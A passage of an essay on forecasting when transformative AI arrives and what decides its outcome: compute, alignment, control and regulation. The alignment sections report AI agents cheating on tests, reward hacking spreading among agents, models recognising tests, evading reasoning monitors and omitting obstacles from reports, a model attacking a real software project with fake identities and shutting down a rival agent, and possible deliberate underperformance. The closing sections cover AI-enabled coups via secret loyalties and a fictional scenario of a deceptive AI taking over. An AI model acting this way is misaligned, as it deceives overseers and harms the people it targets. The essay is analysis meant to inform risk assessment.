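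| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Simulations matching METR's estimate | AI replaces human AI researchers | February 2027 |

Not everyone has moved as far. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can replace human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. A more detailed model isn't necessarily more reliable. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes one with eight. The simpler model predicted that AI would do more than 99% of AI research in late 2032 if compute and algorithms kept improving at the rates of early 2026. This forecast predates METR's report on Anthropic, but it suggests that fairly early dates don't require the most aggressive assumptions about feedback.

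The AI Futures dates are also conditional forecasts, because they assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. That assumption has become less certain. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. For example, if arrival by some date has a 60% chance at full speed and a 20% chance with a deliberate slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown is one in four, the overall forecast should be 50%.

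### Why expected news changes little

A good forecast already takes account of what the forecaster expects to happen, so only surprises should change it. Suppose that several companies are planning a large group of data centers. A forecaster gives the buildout an 80% chance of going ahead, and puts the chance of arrival by a certain date at 0.55 if it does and 0.30 if it doesn't. Before anyone knows, the forecast is

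0.80 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.50

The forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.55 if the companies complete the data centers and falls to 0.30 if they fail. Success changes the forecast less than failure because the forecaster already expected it.

The two changes balance when weighted by their probabilities, since 0.8 × 5 and 0.2 × 20 are both 4. If they didn't, the forecaster would expect the forecast to rise or fall on average, and should already have changed it. If p is the probability that the buildout is completed and d is the difference completion makes to the chance of arrival (here 25 points), then completion raises the forecast by (1 − p) × d and failure lowers it by p × d. At even odds, the forecast would move 12.5 points up or down. If the forecaster was already 99% sure the buildout would be completed, completion would raise the forecast by a quarter of a point.

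The same calculation applies to news that makes the buildout more likely but not certain. If a signed power contract raises the chance of the buildout from 80% to 90%, the chance of arrival rises by 2.5 percentage points, regardless of the sums announced.

METR's estimate for Anthropic was a much bigger surprise, since the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large. Keeping only the few simulations that match the new figure is reasonable if the model is basically right and the world is near one end of its range. But the model may have the wrong structure, given how unlikely it made this result, and in that case those simulations are not a very good guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed and reached no strong conclusion.

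The estimate could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. A forecaster should therefore change the forecast less than if the speedup were certain, though probably still by a lot.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Money pays for the chips and power that supply compute, and developers use that compute to train more capable systems. All of these may rise together, so a forecaster who treats each increase as a separate reason to expect transformative AI will count much of the same evidence several times.

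Suppose the planned data centers affect arrival only by making a very capable system more likely. The chance that such a system appears is 0.875 if the companies build the data centers and 0.25 if they don't. The chance of arrival is 0.6 with the system and 0.2 without it. Arrival then has a probability of 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.55 if the data centers are built and 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30 if they aren't, the same as in the earlier example.

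| What the forecaster has learned | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| The data centers are complete | 0.55 |
| The capable system exists | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The first piece of news alone adds 5 points, and the second alone adds 10. Together they add only 10, because once the forecaster has seen the system, the data centers that helped train it don't change the forecast further.

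A benchmark score already reflects most of the effect of past compute. But benchmarks measure capability imperfectly, so knowing how much compute a developer used may still help in interpreting a surprising score. New data centers can also train later systems and run more copies of the current one, so a forecaster can learn something from chip deliveries due in 2028 that a benchmark score from 2026 can't show.

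The problem also affects forecasts that seem to confirm one another. Lifland and colleagues found in August that time horizon, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for when coding would be automated, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement gives some reassurance that the dates don't result from a mistake in one method. But all three measures rise when the same few companies release better systems, so all three forecasts could fail at once if those systems stopped improving. Several of the group's November methods have a similar problem because they rely on data from Anthropic.

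Company spending on AI is weaker independent evidence that transformative AI will arrive than it looks. Sarma and colleagues reasonably count investment as a useful signal, since investors are risking their own money. But a compute-based forecast already includes the chips the money buys. Investors also read the same benchmarks and timelines as everyone else, so their confidence partly repeats evidence the forecaster already has. And a company can make a good return from AI that falls far short of transforming the world, or may invest mainly to keep up with a rival. Unexpected spending can still change a forecast, chiefly because it will buy more compute than the forecaster assumed.

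Revenue is a little more useful as independent evidence because it depends on customers finding the systems useful. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year, on the scale of the world economy, by about the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this extrapolation some weight but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off.

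### Limits on chips and power

Compute has to keep growing for these forecasts to come true. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data center investment. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

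Money may become the tightest limit. *METR time horizons now 10x year* says that AI companies have made much of their progress by buying more chips, and that further growth on the same scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Some people at the companies therefore used to expect AGI either fairly soon, while spending was still growing quickly, or much later. If growth in the invented table above slowed after 2030 to tenfold every six years, developers would reach 10³⁰ operations in 2039 instead of 2033, and 10³³ in 2057 instead of 2039.

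Physical limits may appear earlier. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project saw a significant chance that limits on chip production and energy, among other things, would soon slow the growth of compute.

Forecasters who assumed that companies would build everything they had announced should lower their forecasts if they learn of such a shortage, but those who had already allowed for delays and cancellations may not need to. The AI Futures forecasters, for example, have already cut their projections of compute growth. Effective compute can also grow faster than the electricity supply, because newer chips do more with each unit of power and better algorithms need less compute. A shortage of new chips may matter more than a shortage of electricity.

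Local opposition could also delay construction. If voters in one county reject a data center, the direct effect on arrival is probably small, because the company can often build in another county after some delay. Such votes would matter more if they led states or the federal government to adopt similar restrictions. A forecaster should estimate how many chips will start work later than expected, or never, rather than count the votes that developers lose.

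### What faster progress adds

Capability measurements currently point to faster progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. A rising trend regularly produces new records, so a record alone should not change a forecast that already assumes the trend. If the best score has been rising by a point a month, a record five points above the last one is expected after five months. If it comes after only two months, the trend accounts for two of those points, and only the other three should affect the forecast.

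METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a human. The newsletter Understanding AI reports time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The time horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

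Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether such changes are real by fitting different curves to four measures and checking how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four, including the index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of faster progress. The best fit used separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary models. One change in how developers build their systems seems to explain the faster progress on both the index and the time horizon, which is another reason not to treat them as independent evidence.

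For a while it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two. Companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and error, and couldn't keep increasing it that fast once it made up most of their training compute. In spring 2026 Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether another acceleration had begun.

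METR's November report is the best evidence so far that AI's help with research has sped up capability gains, at least at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The acceleration is more informative than an ordinary benchmark gain because a forecaster who had projected compute correctly would not have predicted it, and because further acceleration becomes more likely if AI is improving AI research.

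The size of AI's speedup of research is still uncertain. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but the company's progress had only about doubled in speed. They may have overestimated their gains. They may also be writing code much faster but still waiting for compute to run experiments. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR's estimate covers "well specified tasks", and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know how much.

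A single time horizon can also mislead. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI systems can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than those in METR's tests if the results are cheap and easy to check, up from an earlier expectation of about four times. For randomly chosen work inside AI companies, it estimates that they can handle tasks only a third to half as long as METR's. By those ratios, a system with a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks could complete a 240-hour project if the results were easy to check, but only a four- to six-hour task in ordinary company work. Since transformative AI presumably has to do much work that is hard to check, a forecaster who looks only at the most impressive projects will expect it too soon.

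### Is scaling enough?

Some experts doubt that any amount of compute would produce transformative AI with present methods. Cotra's 2020 report, quoted by Karnofsky, describes a version of this view held by people who argued that AI systems needed far more data than humans do, had trouble applying what they learned in one setting to another, and showed little causal reasoning, so transformative AI would require several major breakthroughs. Kokotajlo, who is generally unimpressed by claims that AI has reached a limit, still regarded two limitations as plausible in December 2025: that systems learn much less efficiently from data than humans do, and that they don't keep learning on the job.

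A more mathematical objection is that errors accumulate over a long task. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. By the same reasoning, a system that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length would succeed on fewer than 1% of tasks ten times as long, because 0.6¹⁰ is about 0.006.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller decline as tasks get longer. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of how well 41 language models did realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from American jobs. The models' work was usable without edits about 60% of the time, and this rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that were ten times as long. Perhaps longer tasks don't have proportionately more steps where a single error ruins the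 work, or the models can recover from many of their errors.

The result doesn't settle the matter, partly because the researchers included only tasks that involve substantial text and for which GPT-4 had predicted AI would save time. They project that by 2030 the best systems will do most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time. They regard this as an upper bound because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace, and they think compute, hardware or algorithms may improve more slowly.

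In a compute-based model, this skepticism belongs in the last row of the table, which gives the chance that no affordable amount of compute is enough. If a skeptic raises that chance from 10% to 60% and shrinks the other weights in proportion, the chance of arrival by 2033 drops from 55% to about 24%. People who agree on how many chips companies will buy can also disagree about how much those chips raise the chance of arrival. If compute grew tenfold every year instead of every two years, the chance of arrival by 2030 would rise by about 16 points for the skeptic and by 35 points in the original forecast.

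More compute might raise the chance of transformative AI even if skeptics are right that present methods are not enough. Researchers use compute to run experiments, including experiments on new methods, so having more of it may help them find the missing breakthrough sooner. Kokotajlo also suspects that AI could automate most AI research without first learning as efficiently as a human, and that the automated researchers would then find a way around the remaining limits. That argument depends on AI being able to do original research.

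Progress in mathematics is some evidence that it can. Todd notes that the median researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize for each. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

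It is now hard to deny that present methods can do more than repeat what people already know. But mathematicians can check a proof, and the Redwood Research comparison suggests that AI does best where checking is easy. It is more reasonable to doubt that the same methods will work as well when nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, as in running an organization or choosing a research program. Someone who raised the weight in the last row because AI had never made an original discovery should now lower it, though someone who raised it out of concern about AI's judgment in messy situations has less reason to.

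### How earlier forecasts did

Skeptics and most other forecasters have predicted AI progress poorly over the past two years. Todd is unusually open about making such errors. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most other experts predicted even lower scores than Todd did.

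Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. The "AI 2027" scenario, which many people had found extreme, predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, progress was slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By August they put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

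Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a forecaster would have done well by expecting their six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months. The leaders may have been accurate because they can see unreleased systems, but they also have an interest in making progress sound fast. One good period is not enough to show that outsiders should generally believe them.

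Todd gives two main reasons for underestimating progress. The first is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and were too low when the new one continued. The second is a misunderstanding of how scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects it to keep gaining two points at a time will soon make forecasts that are far too low.

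A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction probably reacted too slowly to earlier evidence. Zvi makes this complaint about the reaction to METR's November report, arguing that many people should have moved their dates months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the speedup. The AI Futures forecasts moved to later dates in December 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. Good forecasts can move in either direction as evidence comes in, so frequent changes like these don't show that the forecasters are careless, but they do suggest that the next revision could shift the dates by years.

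There is little evidence on how accurate longer-range forecasts are. The AI Futures Project thinks that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg did surprisingly well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. However, Moravec's first predicted date has passed without the prediction coming true, and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates are still a year or more away. It is also easy to remember the early forecasters who now look right and forget the rest. Expert surveys have hardly been a better guide. In a 2017 survey that Karnofsky discusses, the median answer for when machines could automate AI research was about 2104.

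Nobody can yet score a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The forecasts that Todd scored mostly concerned benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters were right to expect little wider social effect so far. Todd predicted in 2025 that most of the economy would continue much as normal for a while, and there has been no large effect on GDP or employment. People have therefore underestimated how quickly AI would gain capabilities, but not how quickly it would change the economy. This gives forecasters good reason to bring the date forward if they define transformative AI by what it can do, but less reason if they define it by a change as large as the industrial revolution, because capabilities might keep arriving early without their effects on society doing the same.

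## What could decide the outcome once transformative AI arrives?

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, gives four examples of what might follow if transformative AI arrives in 2030. AI could take over so many tasks that it causes mass unemployment, or it could make energy so plentiful that poverty ends. A totalitarian state could use it to defeat its rivals and make its rule almost permanent. Someone could use it to develop a virus that kills nearly everyone. Each of these changes is big enough to count as transformative, so knowing only that transformative AI has arrived doesn't rule out any of them.

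### Holding arrival fixed

To find out whether a condition is outcome-determining, assume that transformative AI arrives in a particular year, change the condition, and ask whether the odds among outcomes move. In symbols, a condition C passes the test if, for at least one outcome on the forecaster's list,

P(outcome given arrival in year t and C) ≠ P(outcome given arrival in year t and not C)

If we assume that transformative AI arrives, we exclude conditions that make a catastrophe more likely only by making transformative AI more likely. We also need to assume a fixed year of arrival, because safety researchers would have seven more years if it arrived in 2035 rather than 2028. Otherwise, anything that delayed AI would seem to improve the outcome directly, even if only the extra time helped.

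The test is harder to apply than it looks because keeping the date the same often requires changing something else. Suppose transformative AI will arrive in 2028 if chips are plentiful or if companies race, and not otherwise. Then every 2028 arrival without a race has plentiful chips, while some arrivals with a race happen despite a shortage. A forecaster who just compares the two groups might blame the race for a difference in outcomes that comes from the chip supply. A better comparison is between two futures with the same chip supply and the same date, one with a race and one without.

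*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China, without judging whether or when AGI will emerge. Sarma and colleagues argue that such questions are useful in practice because officials who are told that an event has a 20% chance of happening learn little about whether anything they do would change that chance.

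### Do the systems do what their developers intend?

Developers can't write goals directly into a modern AI system. They reward it during training for work that scores well, and it learns whatever behavior earns the reward. If the grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, training rewards both equally. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues something its developers didn't intend. In a weak system, this may waste a user's time. In a system that does most of a company's research, the same habits could lead it to hide mistakes, sabotage work or avoid monitoring. People might not be able to take back control from a system more capable than they are.

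Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has this problem in mind. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that he warned a Toronto audience of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The warning combines two forecasts, how likely AI capable of a takeover is to arrive by then and how likely it is to take over if it does. The second probability must be at least as high as the overall risk of a takeover by then. If "high" means 20% and arrival within three years has a 50% chance, the chance of a takeover given arrival is 40%. Someone who thinks arrival by 2029 is very unlikely could therefore reject the warning and still agree with Christiano about what would follow arrival.

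AI agents already cheat on tests, some far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra and Fable 5.2 are two of the strongest public models, yet Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often, so a system's capability doesn't seem to determine how often it cheats. Even at 0.8%, a company that gave its agents 10,000 such tasks a day would get 80 cases of cheating a day.

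These rates may also understate cheating in the conditions that matter. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A model may also behave better when it notices a test. OpenAI's own results, discussed in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, show that Astra gave more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate, may therefore be one of the harder models to measure.

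One recent incident came close to the hold-fixed test on a small scale. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model failed at first, then submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attack didn't succeed. The institute found that Mythos 5 would carry on even when told its target was a real person with no connection to the test, often after acknowledging it might do harm.

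Anthropic then reran the episode from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the reruns, while three other models under similar conditions did so in 0% to 13%. The gap may reflect differences in ability as well as alignment, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general releases.

Such behavior is hard to find, even for the company that owns the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth was in a batch that the search missed, and Anthropic discovered it in August while preparing material for METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad. This is fairly reassuring about past incidents,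 but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable model would do.

The same limitation affects formal assessments of the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, partly because they probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Partly because of its experience with earlier models, Anthropic also thinks it very unlikely that it has missed a severe misalignment affecting all their behavior. If they did have one, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm.

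*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be very low but not negligible. In its August report, Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). In one of the experiments behind the change, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

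METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

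If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, as METR's reasoning suggests, that safety will disappear as they become capable enough to transform society. METR's finding of "low" risk in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that P(catastrophe given arrival) is low. Anthropic itself lists a related limitation, that its models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Better tests could settle some of this, but Bengio and colleagues say models now more often tell tests from real use. In March, METR (2026) raised the same problem with Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, adds that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, for example to make its developers more willing to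 deploy it or to watch it less closely.

Alignment probably changes the odds of a good outcome after transformative AI arrives, but the measurements so far come from systems too weak to show by how much. There is a good argument that the effect will be small. Customers won't pay for systems that ignore their instructions, so developers may have to solve most of the alignment problem before AI can transform anything. Futures with both transformative AI and badly misaligned systems would then be rare. This is plausible for failures that customers can see, but training can leave hidden failures in place. Mythos 5 was useful enough for selected organizations to rely on it for security work, even though it would attack a stranger's project in a test.

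### Who controls the systems?

If the systems do follow instructions, it matters more who gives them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research group Forethought, notes that seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials to carry out orders. If AI systems replace enough of these people, a small group may no longer need their cooperation.

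Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state or company could staff an army or government with AI systems loyal to that leader personally, which won't refuse illegal orders. Someone at a developer could give a system a secret loyalty that would remain when other institutions use it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They recommend that developers train systems to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful capabilities.

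No group has yet seized a country this way, so the evidence is indirect. Developers already have stronger systems than the public does. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release one to the public until June, according to a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reprinted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Meanwhile, it let selected partners use them to find and fix security flaws. Amodei says this reduced Anthropic's lead and let many companies protect themselves before such models became widely available. But for about four months, one company chose who could use an unusually good hacking tool, and a company with worse intentions could have kept it for itself.

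Control also matters between countries. Pavel, Ke and colleagues, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 study for RAND, imagine eight futures and treat the centralization of AGI development, meaning how few actors carry it out, as a major influence on which countries gain power. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter that introduced the study, describes three of them:

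- In "The New '90s", development is centralized, the United States gains power and everyone else trails behind.
- In "Cold War 2", development is decentralized, which strengthens US rivals, especially China.
- In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads several countries to halt development.

The first two scenarios fit the hold-fixed test fairly well, because AGI emerges in both but the balance of power differs. But they differ in more than the number of actors. In "The New '90s" the centralized program also benefits the United States, and a program in Beijing could be just as centralized. A forecaster should therefore treat how many actors have the leading systems and which actors they are as separate conditions.

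The effect of control also depends on alignment. The invented figures below give the chances of three outcomes after transformative AI arrives: AI escapes human control, a small group takes power, or many people share the benefits.

| | AI escapes control | Small group takes power | Shared benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems obey, one group has them | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Systems obey, several groups have them | 10% | 20% | 70% |
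| Systems don't reliably obey, one group has them | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Systems don't reliably obey, several groups have them | 55% | 10% | 35% |

Having several groups control the systems instead of one raises the chance of shared benefits by 30 percentage points if the systems obey, but by only 5 if they don't. Making the systems obedient raises that chance by 35 points when several groups control them and by 10 when one does. When a single group is in control, alignment makes escapes less likely but makes seizures of power more likely, which offsets most of the gain, because a coup leader needs an obedient system. The effect of each condition depends on the other, so a forecaster has to estimate them together.

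In the table, having several groups makes an escape slightly more likely, on the assumption that rivals would cut corners. Experts disagree about how dangerous rivalry is. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes papers on how a race could destabilize relations between states, but also one by Sarah Kreps on how faster AGI development could make them more stable. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race with game theory and finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could give rivals a reason to cooperate against the spread of AGI. If these experts are right that the number of rivals matters, control can help determine the outcome, but it is not yet much help in predicting it because they disagree about whether more rivals would make the outcome better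 or worse.

Control at the moment of arrival might also matter less than it seems. A leader whose rivals are three months behind may have little time to use its advantage, unless takeoff is very fast, and thieves could copy a system that its owner meant to keep secret. RAND's scenarios can't be used to estimate how often either would happen, because RAND chose the eight stories and they are not a sample of possible futures. They do show that different distributions of power are conceivable, and they give reasons to think centralization contributes to them.

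### What can public institutions require?

Governments could influence both alignment and control by requiring developers to test their systems, let outsiders inspect them, report accidents or stop using a dangerous model. Several have begun to do some of this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) describe the main laws.

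| Law | Takes effect | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days; protects whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
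| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other state laws, with annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

Fines can be far larger under the EU law than under New York's. A first fine in New York could cost the smallest company covered by the law at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. For Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September 2026, the limit would be about 0.0015%, whereas a fine of 3% under the EU law would be nearly $2 billion. A small fine can still influence a company that cares about its reputation, but it won't deter one that thinks it is about to build the most valuable technology in history.

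Nobody knows whether rules like these change the outcome of transformative AI, because it hasn't arrived, and the evidence so far concerns earlier steps. A rule has to change what developers do, and that change has to make a catastrophe less likely. If an audit requirement has a 50% chance of making a developer more careful, and greater care reduces the chance of a catastrophe after arrival from 20% to 15%, the requirement reduces that chance to 17.5%. A forecaster who assumed full compliance would overstate the benefit by a factor of two.

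Even the effect of California's law on AI companies' behavior is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before the law took effect, so it can't be credited with all the frameworks that exist now. Anthropic had a framework, and its models still broke into other people's systems. Anthropic disclosed those incidents, but it would be difficult to show whether it did so because of the law, its own policy or the likelihood that the news would have come out anyway.

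Laws may do more than voluntary promises because legislatures are slower to change laws than companies are to change their own policies. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic can change its main voluntary safety policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. However, companies can lobby for weaker laws. Zvi thought Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. Amodei replied to such criticism partly by pointing out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California adopted.

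*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Zvi, quotes an essay by David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in 2026. Robinson argues that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and talk about the companies' culture. Zvi goes further, arguing that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture because people determined to get around them will find a way. This may be too pessimistic, since an outside inspector can sometimes catch what a company's culture would let through. But it fits the state laws, which depend heavily on what developers choose to write and report. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with nonpublic data and concluded that, in words quoted by KSL, the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A regulator who had read only that version would have underestimated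 the acceleration.

The laws are also better suited to products than to what companies do internally. Restricting market access has little direct effect on a system that its developer uses only for its own research, which is where a misaligned system might do the most damage. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over models that escaped test environments. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The investigations could therefore be an early test of how far the law extends.

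A government can cut off the use of a leading model almost at once, without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, and Kumari reports that Anthropic had to suspend access to both. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month. The episode doesn't show that officials would know when to use this power. KSL also notes that the Trump administration has otherwise encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

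### One decision, two endings

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, combines all three conditions. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, but they can't prove it, and a Chinese company is close behind. After the news leaks, a committee of company and government officials has to decide in October whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

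In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Engineers remove the warning signs without fixing the cause, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. People gradually give AI more authority, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who find that it has been deceiving them. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds new systems whose written reasoning people can follow. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) still arrives, but it obeys the committee, and most people become very well off.

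Both endings of AI 2027 share one history of chips, algorithms and capabilities up to October 2027. In the scenario, compute and capability gains lead to the committee's decision but don't determine what follows it. If Agent-4 counts as transformative AI, the scenario matches the hold-fixed test, because transformative AI arrives on the same date in both endings and the committee's choice differs. If transformative AI means superintelligence, the match is looser, because superintelligence arrives some months later in the ending where the committee slows down. In that ending the government also gives OpenBrain other companies' chips, so the committee's choice isn't the only difference.

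The choice is so powerful because of several earlier assumptions: the warning signs appear while people can still act on them, a few people can stop the leading company, and the company's lead over China is long enough for repairs. Without the first assumption, the committee would have nothing to discuss. The better ending leaves the committee with extraordinary power, so that ending does much more to solve the alignment problem than the problem of who controls the AI.

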